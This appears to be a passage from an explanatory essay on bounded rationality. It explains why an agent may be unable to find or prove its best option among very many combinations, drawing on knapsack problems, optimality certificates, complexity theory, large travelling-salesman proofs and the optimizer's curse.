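# Why an agent cannot be certain it has found its best option in a large finite set

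## What it means not to know your own best option

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a machine. The theory's standard advice is to take the best available option. An agent can be unable to follow that advice even when it has only finitely many options and knows every relevant fact about each of them.

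Suppose the director of a foundation has a fixed budget and forty projects she could fund. She knows what each project costs and has given each a score for how much it is worth to her. Funding several projects is worth the sum of their scores. She must fund each project in full or not at all. There are no hidden costs and no risk that a project will fail. Even so, she cannot say which affordable combination has the highest total score.

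Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker who has to fill a bag with the most valuable load under a weight limit. Firms meet it when they choose among investments, and the basic model in the University of Nottingham's *Benchmark Datasets in Capital Budgeting* is the director's problem in symbols. Write p for a project's value, c for its cost and B for the budget, and let x be 1 if she funds the project and 0 if she does not. Her task is to

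maximise p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₄₀x₄₀, subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₄₀x₄₀ ≤ B.

Each x has two possible settings, so forty projects give 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. If the budget equals half the total cost of all forty projects, at least half of these combinations are still affordable, because whenever a combination exceeds the budget, the projects it leaves out cost less than the budget.

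### Options, utilities and the best option

An option is something the agent can choose, and the option set is all of its options. The director's options are the combinations of projects she can afford, not the individual projects. This is easy to forget because her list shows only the forty projects.

Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. In the director's case the utility of a combination is its total score. Where outcomes are uncertain, decision theorists use expected utility, the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives a standard formula:

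EU(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) · U(Oᵢ)

Here A is the option, the Oᵢ are its possible outcomes, and P(Oᵢ | A) is the agent's probability for an outcome given that it takes A. (Causal decision theory, a rival version of the theory, computes the probabilities a little differently, but the difference doesn't affect the director's case.) The best option is the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's own probabilities and utilities. Someone with other tastes might rank the combinations differently, but the director is looking for the one that is best by her own.

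She would face the same kind of problem if the projects were risky. If a project is worth 10 points when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, and she thinks success is 70 per cent likely, she can score it at 7 points. She would then combine forty expected scores instead of forty certain ones.

A finite set of options always has a best one, or several that tie for best. To see why, suppose you compare two options, keep the better one (or either if they tie), and then compare it with each remaining option in the same way. The option you end up with is at least as good as all the others. An infinite set may have no best option. If someone offers to pay you any whole number of pounds you name, every answer is worse than some other answer. Hedden notes a similar problem with ranking every proposition. It would be very good if someone had discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, and better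 still if the discoverer had also put $10,000 in Hedden's bank account, so perhaps no proposition is best.

The director does not face that difficulty. A right answer exists, and she has every number that determines it. The comparison procedure that proves it exists would also find it, if she could carry out about a trillion comparisons.

A smaller case shows how a shortcut can miss the best option. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) gives an example with ten items and a weight limit of 265. One obvious rule is to take items in order of value per unit of weight until the next one doesn't fit. This rule picks five items with a total value of 322 and a total weight of 223. Even the lightest remaining item, at 43, is then one unit too heavy. The best selection has only three items, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. It includes the item ranked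 eighth by value per unit of weight and leaves out the item ranked first. A person could find this selection by checking all 1,024 subsets of the ten items, but the director has too many subsets to check.

### Ideal and bounded agents

Traditional economics described an agent who never has this trouble. Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists what the theory assumed its "economic man" had: ample knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences, and "a skill in computation" good enough to work out which course of action he would rank highest. The ideal agent of decision theory goes further and reasons without effort, limit or error. It is also certain of everything that follows from what it knows, an assumption called logical omniscience. Given the forty costs and scores, it would know the best option at once.

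Every person and every computer is a bounded agent, with limited time, memory and computing power. Simon saw no evidence that people perform the classical calculations in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind.

Writers disagree about how much decision theory itself idealises agents. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, hold that the theory assumes agents can identify the option they most prefer in any finite set, however large. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, reads the theory more modestly, as picking out the option that best fits an agent's goals given its information, whatever goes through the agent's mind. On that reading, agents don't have to compute expected utilities consciously, so the fact that people rarely do is no objection to the theory.

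This seems right, but it does not help the director much. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that an agent whose choices always agree with the best option must somehow have solved the problem of finding it. If the problem is too hard for any process the agent could run, conscious or otherwise, its choices will not always agree with the best option. One can still say that the director *ought* to take the best option. Whether it makes sense to say this to someone who cannot find that option is a further question, and much of the subject depends on the answer.

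### Four things an agent may not know about itself

An agent's decision situation consists of its probabilities, utilities and available options. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein state that an agent with coherent probabilities will be certain which of its options are rational if it is certain what its decision situation is and certain which options are rational in any given decision situation. An agent can fall short of this by not knowing which options it has, what it believes and wants, or what its beliefs and utilities imply about the options. It may also not know what it will choose, which is a separate matter from knowing what it should choose.

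Agents are often wrong about which options they have. Hedden describes a hiker, Jane, who comes to a fast creek that reaches to mid-thigh. She can ford it, and fording it would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for turning back. In a case from Schwarz, an agent thinks her options are A and B when they are really A and C, and both B and C are better than A. It seems wrong to tell her to do C, which she does not know is open to her, and pointless to tell her to do B, which is not open to her. According to *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract on the question, philosophers have written little about how an agent comes to have the option set it has. The director does not have this problem, because anyone can check whether a combination is affordable by adding up its costs.

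An agent may also be unsure of its own beliefs and wants. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that nobody can tell by introspection whether her probability for something is .523924357 or .523924358. That difference usually matters little, but they also mention the person in a sudden crisis who cannot tell what she thinks or wants at all. The director would be in a similar position if she could not decide whether a clinic mattered to her more than a library, and better arithmetic would not help. In the case as described, however, she has her scores and is sure of them.

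An agent can also be uncertain about what she will choose. Even if the director learns which combination is best, she might doubt that she will vote for it when a persuasive colleague pleads for a project it leaves out. Hedden notes that such doubts about one's self-control can lead to conflicting claims about what one ought to do. But these doubts concern her future conduct and do not change how the combinations rank.

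The director does not know what her beliefs and utilities imply. She knows her options, in the sense that she can recognise one when she sees it, and she knows her costs and scores. She also knows the rule, which is to take the affordable combination with the highest total. But she does not know which combination that is, given her forty pairs of numbers. In Isaacs and Levinstein's terms, she can be certain what her decision situation is and still be uncertain which option is rational in it.

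Her ignorance differs from ordinary uncertainty about the world. Bossaerts and colleagues compare their ten-item knapsack with a choice among ten securities, each of which pays $1 or nothing with equal chance. The investor is missing facts, but she receives imperfect signals about each security over thirty periods and can use them to improve her estimates. The person packing the knapsack has all the facts at the start. If someone told her the answer, it would be something that already followed from what she knew.

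An agent may not know its best option even when it has only two. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent with two options. One pays 0.6, and the other pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1 and probably infeasible to compute. The definition of π determines which option is better, but the agent cannot tell which it is. The director can add up the totals for any two of her options in a minute, so her difficulty comes from the number of comparisons.

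The director seems to have a best option even before she has made the comparisons, because her scores already settle which combination has the higher total. Murawski and Bossaerts come close to denying this. They argue that where finding the optimum is intractable, the preferences it is supposed to represent are effectively incomplete. That may be a fair description of what she is disposed to do. If you showed her two combinations she had never considered and gave her no time to add, she might have no settled preference between them. But if she picked the one with the lower total, she would recognise a mistake as soon as she did the sum, and it is hard to see what she would have been mistaken about if there had been no fact about which combination was better by her own standards.

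### Being certain, being confident and being right by luck

The director may settle on the best combination without knowing that it is the best. If she drew it out of a hat, she is right by luck. If she has good reason to think her method finds the best combination nine times in ten, she can be confident, and might put the probability that she has found it at 0.9. To be certain, she needs grounds that rule out a better combination, such as a complete search or a proof. Feeling sure is not enough, since people can feel sure about the wrong combination.

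She might also be confident that her choice is *close* to the best while doubting that it *is* the best. The two can come a long way apart, as an experiment by Murawski and Bossaerts shows. They gave twenty people eight knapsack problems on a computer, with two attempts of up to four minutes at each. The screen displayed the total value and weight of the current selection, so nobody had to do the adding. Participants found the best selection in only 37.4 per cent of attempts. Yet the selections they submitted were worth, on average, 97.4 per cent of the best possible value. (Filling the knapsack at random would have given 85.3 per cent.)

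The successes were not mostly luck. Participants submitted 14 different selections on average, and Murawski and Bossaerts calculate that random search would have found the best one about 10 per cent of the time. But the people who succeeded do not seem to have been certain that they had. Of those who found the best selection on their first attempt at a problem, 31.2 per cent failed to find it on their second. Murawski and Bossaerts infer that participants mostly did not realise they had found the solution. The figure does not quite show this, because some participants may have known they were right the first time and forgotten the selection by the second, while some who succeeded twice may have been unsure both times. Still, it would be surprising for so many people to abandon an answer they knew was correct, especially with only ten or so items to choose from.

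Views differ on what rationality asks of someone like the director. On one view, she ought to take the best option even if she cannot find it, and her inability to find it is at most an excuse. On a second, she should aim for an option that is good enough by a standard she sets. On a third, she should stop thinking when the expected benefit of more thought no longer justifies the time and effort. On a fourth, she should assign probabilities to what she has not worked out, as she would to tomorrow's weather, and choose accordingly. Two disputes divide these views. One is over a regress, since deciding how long to think is itself a decision that may need thought. The other is over how far an agent can know its own mind and its own coming choice. An agent that is unsure of its probabilities, its utilities or what it will do may be unable to tell whether it is following any of this advice.

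## Why the best option in a finite set can stay unknown

The foundation director has about 1.1 trillion combinations of her forty projects to compare. A computer that scored a million of them every second would need about 13 days. With sixty projects, the same computer would need about 36,500 years. Each extra project doubles the number of combinations, so a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more projects in the same time.

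Option sets reach this size when each option consists of several smaller choices. Twenty choices with three possibilities each make about 3.5 billion plans. A driver who must visit fifteen towns, starting and ending in one of them, has about 44 billion routes, counting each route and its reverse as one. A complete search of a finite set would end eventually, but perhaps not within anyone's lifetime. How much of that search an agent can skip depends on what it knows about how its options are related.

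### Searching without any clue

Suppose an agent may keep one of N sealed envelopes. Each contains a cheque, and the agent knows nothing about the amounts. It may open as many envelopes as it likes before it chooses. If it has opened all but one and the largest cheque so far is for £900, the last envelope may still contain a cheque for £901, because the amounts already seen place no limit on the remaining one. This is true whatever order the agent opened them in. Without more information about the amounts, it must open every envelope to be certain it has found the largest cheque.

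If the agent knows that no cheque exceeds £1,000 and it finds one for £1,000, it can stop, certain that no other cheque is larger, however many envelopes remain. Much of the mathematics of optimisation consists of ways to establish an upper limit like this.

Without a ceiling, the agent's chance of having seen the largest cheque rises only in proportion to the number of envelopes it opens. If it opens the N envelopes in random order, the largest cheque is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so the chance that the agent has seen it after k envelopes is k/N. To be 95 per cent confident, the agent must open 95 per cent of the envelopes. If the director scored a million combinations at random, her chance of having scored the best one would be about one in 1.1 million.

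She could do far better if she only wanted a high-ranking option. Suppose she draws combinations at random and keeps the best. Each draw has a 99 per cent chance of missing the top 1 per cent, so the chance of missing it on all 299 draws is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. After 299 draws, she can therefore be 95 per cent confident that she has an option in the top 1 per cent. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the set, so the same number of draws is enough for ten thousand options or a trillion.

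An option can rank very high and still be worth much less than the best. Suppose forty projects all cost the same, their scores run from 1 to 40, and the budget covers twenty of them. The best selection is the twenty with the highest scores, which total 610. A random selection of twenty is worth 410 on average, and one that only just makes the top 1 per cent is worth about 496. A selection can therefore outrank 99 per cent of the others and still be nearly a fifth short of the best. In a more extreme case, if only one code in 10,000 opens a combination lock, the wrong codes all tie for second place and are all useless. A high rank is useful only if the values near the top are close together, which random draws alone do not guarantee.

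### How structure permits a proof

The director has more information than the agent with the envelopes, because she knows how each total depends on the individual scores. A case with four projects and a budget of 10 is small enough to work out by hand.

| Project | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 2.00 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 1.50 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |

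A and B together cost 9 and are worth 17. The director suspects this is the best she can do and wants to prove it.

Suppose she could fund a fraction of a project and get the same fraction of its value for that fraction of its cost. The best plan would then be easy to find, because she would spend each unit of money where it brought the most value. She would fund A and B in full and spend the last unit on a sixth of C, for a total value of 18.5. Every real selection is also a plan of this kind, with each fraction equal to 0 or 1, so no real selection can be worth more than 18.5. Since all the values are whole numbers, none can be worth more than 18.

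She now has a selection worth 17 and knows that no selection can be worth more than 18. The optimality gap is the difference between the value of the best option found and a proven upper limit on any option's value. Her gap is 1, so she can be certain that A and B together are worth at most one point less than the best selection, even though she has looked at only one.

To close the gap, she splits the selections into those with C and those without it, and works out a ceiling for each group. With C, she has 4 units of money left. The best fractional use of them is four-fifths of A, which brings the total to 17. No selection that includes C can therefore beat A and B, so she rules out that group. Without C, the ceiling is still 18, so she splits the remaining selections by whether they include D.

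| Selections | Best plan if fractions are allowed | Total | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | A, B, one-sixth of C | 18.5 | 18 |
| C in | C, four-fifths of A | 17 | 17 |
| C out | A, B, one-third of D | 18.33 | 18 |
| C out, D in | D, A, half of B | 17.5 | 17 |
| C out, D out | A, B | 17 | 17 |

Every selection either includes C, or leaves out C and includes D, or leaves out both. No selection in any of these groups can be worth more than 17, so A and B are the best selection. Mathematicians call this method branch and bound. The completed table is an optimality certificate, a checkable proof that no option in the set is better than the one found.

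A sceptical colleague could check the ceilings without knowing how to find the best fractional plan. To check the ceiling of 18.5, he charges each option 1.5 points per unit of money it uses and calls its value minus this charge its surplus. The surplus is 2.5 points for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −0.5 for D, so no selection can have a total surplus above 3.5. No affordable selection incurs charges above 15. Since a selection's value is its surplus plus its charges, it can't exceed 18.5. Any price per unit gives a valid ceiling, but a poorly chosen price gives a high one. A price of 1, for example, gives a ceiling of 22. Mathematicians call prices used in this way a dual solution, and proofs of optimality for much larger problems depend on them.

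With four projects, this saves little because there are only sixteen selections. With forty, if a ceiling rules out a group after the director has decided on only five projects, she can skip about 34 billion selections at once. But she may not be able to rule out a group that early. If the ceilings are loose, she may have to keep splitting groups until she has listed nearly every selection.

There is often a quicker way to solve her particular problem. Suppose her budget is £1 million and every cost is a whole number of thousands. A computer can fill in a table that gives, for each amount of money up to the budget, the best total obtainable from the first project alone, then from the first two, and so on. Each new entry takes one comparison, between leaving the new project out and funding it while making the best use of the remaining money on the earlier projects. The table already contains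 the best totals for those earlier projects. It needs only about 40,000 entries, so a laptop can find her best option quickly when costs are of this kind.

The table depends on the costs coming in coarse units and the values adding up. Each extra digit of precision in the costs makes the table ten times as long, and with costs of a dozen digits or more it would be no better than listing all the combinations. The table also stops working if, for example, two clinics are worth less together because they serve the same town. The best use of the remaining money then depends on which projects she has already funded as well as on how much is left. If every combination had its own unrelated score, her problem would be the same as the one with the envelopes.

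### Refuting a claim of optimality and proving one

It is much easier to show that an option is not the best than to show that it is. If a colleague claims that A and B are the best selection, one better selection would refute him, and anyone could check it by adding up its costs and values. Proving him right requires an argument that covers every selection.

Computer scientists make this difference precise with polynomial time. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. For an input of length 60, a method that takes n³ steps needs 216,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than a billion billion. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there an affordable selection worth at least 18?" belongs to NP,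 because such a selection is the proof. coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every correct "no" has such a proof. "Is this selection the best?" belongs to coNP, because a better selection proves the "no".

Nobody has found a form of proof that is always short when a selection *is* the best, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. The knapsack question is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly translate any question in NP into a knapsack question. If best selections always had short proofs of optimality, one could prove a "no" to any question in NP by translating it, presenting the best selection with its proof, and showing that its value falls short of the target. Every question in NP would then have short proofs for "no" as well as for "yes", and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists conjecture that they are different.

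A proof of the conjecture that NP and coNP differ would also settle the better-known problem of P versus NP, by showing that P and NP differ. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly answer "no" as well as "yes" to any question in NP, and a record of its work would serve as the proof, so NP would equal coNP.

Both problems remain open. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, includes P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved. In November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result concerns the permanent, a sum of products taken from a square grid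 of numbers. Anthropic's paper shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the conjecture had been considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Proving it does not settle P versus NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that no human mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof, although the proof-checking program Lean had accepted it.

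Even if the conjectures are true, a particular agent may still be able to confirm that it has found its best option. The conjectures imply that no method is fast on every knapsack and that some knapsacks have no short proof of optimality, but any given knapsack may have one, as the one with four projects did. Fortnow remarks that, apart from code-breaking, few practical problems remain for which people would still need P to equal NP.

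For some kinds of very large option set, the best option is always easy to find and to prove best. In a city of 20 by 20 blocks where every street runs one way, either north or east, a driver has about 138 billion routes from the south-west corner to the north-east corner. We can prove that a route is the fastest by giving each junction a number, with 0 at the start, so that the number never rises along a stretch of street between neighbouring junctions by more than the time it takes to drive that stretch. No route can then reach the destination in less time than the number there, so a route that takes exactly that time is the fastest. This proof requires checking only 840 stretches. The shortest driving times from the start to each junction are the right numbers to use, and they are quick to find.

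An agent can also be certain of the cheapest way to assign a hundred workers to a hundred jobs when each pairing has its own cost. There are more than 10¹⁵⁷ assignments, but computers can quickly find a list of prices for the workers and jobs that can be used to prove that a particular assignment is the cheapest. The number of options is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can be certain of the best one. It matters more whether one argument can rule out many options at once.

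### What proof has cost for the travelling salesman

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every stop on a list and returns to the start. It is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The problem also has the best public record of how much computation it takes to be certain that a tour is the shortest. A team centred on the University of Waterloo has published the dates, computing times and bounds for a series of very large tours.

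The University of Waterloo's *korea81998* quotes a newspaper claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between 22 cities. The claim assumes the computer must check every tour. The same page describes a proven shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The number of possible tours of those bars is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros.

The method resembles the director's proof, but it allows fractions of links instead of fractions of projects. Each link between two stops gets a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers must satisfy rules that hold for every real tour. The numbers on the links at each stop must add up to two, because the salesman arrives once and leaves once. For any group of stops, the numbers on the links that cross its boundary must add up to at least two, because he has to enter the group and leave it. A computer can find the shortest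 fractional tour under these rules, and no real tour can be shorter. Whenever the answer contains fractions, the program looks for another rule that every real tour satisfies but the fractional tour violates. Mathematicians call these added rules cutting planes, and each one can raise the lower limit on the length of a real tour.

When new rules stop helping, the program splits the tours into groups. The University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation* gives an example from a tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience stores. The team's best tour was 4,147 seconds above the proven lower limit. The links crossing the boundary around one set of stops added up to 2.8, but a real tour crosses any boundary an even number of times, so it had to cross this one either twice or at least four times. The program calculated a new limit for each case, and the lower of the two reduced the gap to 1,526 seconds.

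According to *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026), this procedure must end with the optimum if it ends at all, because the new rules never exclude an optimal tour and the splitting covers every remaining possibility that could contain one.

An agent can hold an excellent option for a long time without knowing whether it is the best, as happened in the search for the shortest tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments. The University of Waterloo's *NL57912 Computation* reports that the team began work on 3 September 2020. Three days later, the LKH program found a tour of 20,253,564 metres. LKH, written by Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University, improves tours by exchanging a few links at a time. The tour was only 502 metres longer than the shortest possible, or about one part in 40,000, but nobody could know that yet. A new version of LKH saved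 another 186 metres by the end of the month, and then the improvements stopped.

The team had some reason to think it already had the best tour, because in two earlier projects, with American historic sites and British pubs, the tour from LKH had later proved optimal. But when the search for a proof began in November, the proven lower limit on tour length was 2,098 metres below the length of the team's tour. By 26 February 2021 the search had used 68 years of computer time (counted as time on a single processor core), and the gap was still 359 metres. That night the search found a tour 131 metres shorter than the best one known. Helsgaun's program combined the two tours and saved a further 185 metres within hours. The search eventually proved that the result was optimal, but only after working through 386,025 groups of tours. If the team had trusted the earlier pattern and stopped in October,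 it would have wrongly concluded that its tour was the best.

The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Helsgaun received the data for the Korean bars on 10 December 2024 and the next day had a tour of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days of walking. By 14 December, three independent runs had produced tours of the same length. The team was confident that this was very close to the optimum, but proving that it was exactly the optimum took until March 2025 and about 44 years of computer time in all.

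| Stops | Year solved | Groups examined in the search | Total computer time | Time from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years | 10 months |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years | 18 months |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years | 6 months |
| 40,426 Japanese stores | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years | 2 months |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years | 3 months |

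The Korean problem has the most stops but needed by far the smallest search. The team had spent longer on cutting planes and chosen its splits more carefully, but it could not say whether better methods or a lucky example made the difference, because it lacked the computing power for enough trials. The team wrote about the Dutch problem that one can hardly tell beforehand whether the pattern of stops will make a proof easier. An agent that wants certainty may therefore be unable to tell in advance how much computation it will need.

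Small problems can be hard, too. Concorde, the program behind these proofs, can typically solve a Japanese problem of 13,571 stops on its default settings. Yet *A Surface-Based Formulation of the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) reports that Concorde took 411,222 seconds, about 4.7 days, to solve a problem of only 199 cities designed to be difficult. A simple rule of thumb found a tour in under a second, but it was 5.69 per cent longer than the shortest one.

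Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding it. According to the University of Waterloo, the record for the largest traveling salesman problem solved rose from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 points in 2006. In 1954, George Dantzig and two colleagues could print their tour in one figure and the proof in another, and a reader could verify it by hand. The University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* (2007) puts the computing time for the 85,900-point problem at about 136 years on a single processor. The work was spread over clusters of machines between February 2005 and April 2006, and few people could repeat it to check the answer.

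*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a certificate that a tour of length 142,382,641 is the shortest possible. The certificate contains the tour, a tree that divides all possible tours into groups, and numbers that give a lower limit on the tour lengths in each group. A separate program checks that the rules behind the limits hold for every tour, and then that each group's limit is above 142,382,640. Since all lengths are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641. The check took about 569 hours, roughly one two-thousandth of the time needed to solve the problem on the same type of processor.

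Even this certainty depends on software and hardware. Ordinary software rounds its numbers, and a rounding error could push a lower limit too high and make the proof invalid. Applegate and colleagues avoid this by using arithmetic that adds and subtracts without rounding. Someone who relies on their certificate still has to trust the 6,646 lines of the checking program and the machine that runs it. That trust seems reasonable, but it is different from working through a short proof oneself.

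When an option can't be proven to be the best, it may still be possible to prove that it is close to the best. The University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* lists proven shortest tours through as many as 119,614 stars, which is more stops than in the Korean bars tour. For 2,079,471 stars, it gives a tour of nearly 29 million parsecs that is at most 213.4 parsecs longer than the shortest possible. (A parsec is about 3.26 light years.) For 1,331,906,450 stars, the University of Waterloo's *1,331,906,450 Stars* gives a tour of 4,961,937,077 parsecs and a proven lower limit of 4,943,597,110, so the tour is less than 0.4 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

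That gap is an upper limit on the team's error. The team thinks the actual error is likely much smaller and that most of the gap comes from a weak lower limit. Finding a better tour would narrow the gap, but so would proving a higher lower limit, even if the tour stayed the same. An agent with a gap of 0.4 per cent knows that further search can't improve its result by more than that, whereas knowing that an option ranks in the top 1 per cent doesn't limit how much better the best option could be.

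### When the values are only estimates

In all these problems, the agent can work out the exact value of any option it considers. Often, though, an agent can only try an option and observe a result that varies from trial to trial. "Best" then means the highest average result over an unlimited number of trials, which differs from the highest expected utility by the agent's own probabilities. The agent may easily identify the option that looks best on its present evidence and still be very unsure which option has the highest true average.

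Take a commuter with two routes to work. Her journey times on each vary from day to day with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of ten minutes. One route is a minute faster on average, but she doesn't know which. She decides to try each route n times and pick the one with the lower average. If the variation follows the usual bell curve, she needs

n = 2 × (1.645 × σ / Δ)²

trials of each route to keep her chance of picking the wrong one to 5 per cent. Here σ is the standard deviation, Δ is the true difference, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 per cent of a bell curve in one tail. With a difference of one-tenth of the standard deviation, n comes to 542. The commuter would need 1,084 mornings, about three years without a day off.

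If the difference were half a minute, she would need four times as many trials. To cut her chance of error to 1 per cent, she would need twice as many. No finite number of trials would bring it to zero, because a long run of luck can always favour the slower route. There are only two options here, and she can try both as often as she likes, but she can never be certain which is faster. (Whether a minute a day justifies the trouble depends on the value of further investigation.)

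Statisticians and computer scientists call this problem best-arm identification, after a gambler who pulls the arms of several slot machines to learn which pays best on average. More options make the task harder, since each one is another chance to be misled. Suppose there are 1,000 options and the best is ahead of all the others by a tenth of a standard deviation. By a simple calculation, it takes about 3,000 trials of each option, or three million in all, to be 95 per cent sure that none of the 999 inferior options will overtake the best by luck.

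An agent can save many of these trials if some options are clearly worse than others. It tries every option a few times, drops those so far behind that bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and spends the remaining trials on the rest. This helps little when the leading options are close together. If two of them tie exactly, the agent can never confirm it, however many trials it runs, because it cannot distinguish a tie from a very small difference. Researchers therefore often ask only for an option that is very probably within some small distance of the best.

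The option with the highest estimate will also usually turn out worse than estimated. Suppose the director considers several projects that are all truly worth 50 points, and the errors in her estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each estimate is right on average, but she will choose the project with the highest one, which is likely to be high because its error was large and favourable. With 10 projects, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, so she will expect about 65 points and get 50. The overestimate grows as she considers more projects, to about 2.5 standard deviations with 100 projects and 3.2 with 1,000.

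The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The effect is usually smaller when the options' true values differ, because the leading option may be ahead partly on merit. An optimality certificate does not prevent the curse, because it proves only that a combination has the highest total according to the scores the director entered, and such a combination will tend to contain projects she has overrated.

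Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the agent would have expected before seeing any evidence, and to move less reliable estimates further. Suppose the director knows that projects of this kind are worth 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. She estimates one project at 70 points, with an error of 10, and another at 66, with an error of 3. The adjustment lowers the first to 60 and the second to about 65, which puts the second ahead. If her assumptions about such projects are right, the option she picks after adjustment will be worth, on average, what she expects. But when all the estimates are equally unreliable, the adjustment lowers the high ones without changing their order. The director then has a better forecast of her leading project's value, but that project is no more likely to be the best.

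## The view that the best option binds even when it cannot be found

The simplest view is that the foundation director ought to fund the best combination, however hard it is to find. On this view, failing to find it may be forgivable, but she still hasn't done what she ought to do. The view comes from the standard model of decision theory, in which agents never have to search for their best option.

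### How the standard model removes the search

Leonard Savage set out one version of the model in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Richard Jeffrey set out another in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). As Schwarz explains, Savage treats an option as a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. For Jeffrey, options, states and outcomes are all propositions, and choosing an option means making a proposition true.

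Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, works through one of Jeffrey's examples. A dinner guest has to bring one bottle of wine but cannot remember whether her hosts are serving chicken or beef. She gives chicken a probability of 0.6. White wine goes with chicken and red with beef, and she values bringing the right wine at 10 and the wrong one at 0. White has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and red has 4, so she ought to bring white.

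Unlike a reader, the guest in the model does not have to do this sum. The model requires her probabilities to be coherent, which means they obey three rules. No probability is below 0. A proposition that is true in every possible state has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

These rules are enough to make the foundation director certain of her best combination. Let F be a full statement of her costs, scores and budget. Let M be the statement that a particular combination, the one that is in fact best, has the highest total score within her budget.

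1. F settles M by arithmetic, so no possible state makes F true and M false. "F and not M" therefore has probability 0.
2. The director is certain of F, so F has probability 1.
3. F is true either together with M or without it. The probabilities of "F and M" and "F and not M" must therefore add up to 1, so "F and M" has probability 1.
4. M is true whenever "F and M" is true, so M has probability 1 too.

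The proof is the same for four hundred projects as for four, and it does not involve time. If the projects were risky, F would also have to include the director's probabilities, and she would have to be certain of those too (whether anyone can be is a separate dispute). The second rule introduces the assumption of logical omniscience, because a mathematical truth holds in every possible state.

Some theorists doubt that an agent should ever be certain of a claim like F. *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (Pollock 2002) mentions the principle of strict coherence, on which only necessary truths have probability 1. The director might, for example, have misread a cost. But she would doubt only the figures, and would still be certain that *if* F is true, then M is.

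A real director who has no idea which combination is best therefore has incoherent probabilities, even if every calculation she has done is correct.

### A standard of correctness and a method of choice

Defenders of the view can hold that the model defines the right choice, even if real people fail to make it, and leaves open how anyone should look for it. Similarly, the right answer to a long multiplication is the product, even for a child who has not learned to multiply and so could not use "write down the product" as a method.

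Philosophers draw the same distinction in ethics. In the title of a 1971 paper, R. E. Bales asked whether act-utilitarianism is an account of what makes acts right or a procedure for making decisions. If it is only an account of what makes acts right, people's inability to use it to make decisions does not refute it.

The standard also helps measure mistakes, since without a best option it would be hard to say how far anyone had fallen short. Murawski and Bossaerts could report how close people's knapsacks came to the best possible value only because they knew that value. The Waterloo team didn't know how much too long its early tour of the Dutch monuments was until it had the shortest tour for comparison.

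But an option can serve as a benchmark without the agent being obliged to choose it. A coach can compare a runner's time with the world record without thinking that the runner ought to break it. Nobody thinks the Waterloo team did anything wrong in September 2020 by not yet having the shortest tour. The argument from measurement supports the claim that there is a best option, but a further argument is needed to show that an agent ought to choose it.

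Defenders can reply by separating excuses from justifications. A person with a justification did the right thing, while a person with an excuse did the wrong thing but does not deserve blame. On this view, if the director searches carefully for a week and ends up three points short of the best total, she chose wrongly but has an excuse. She would have no excuse if she had waited until the last afternoon and funded whatever was on top of the pile. *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (Howard-Snyder, 1997) makes a similar point about morality, where ignorance does not excuse people if it comes from their own callousness or self-deception. The defender can keep one fixed standard and still blame people only for what they could have helped.

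### The novice and the chess champion

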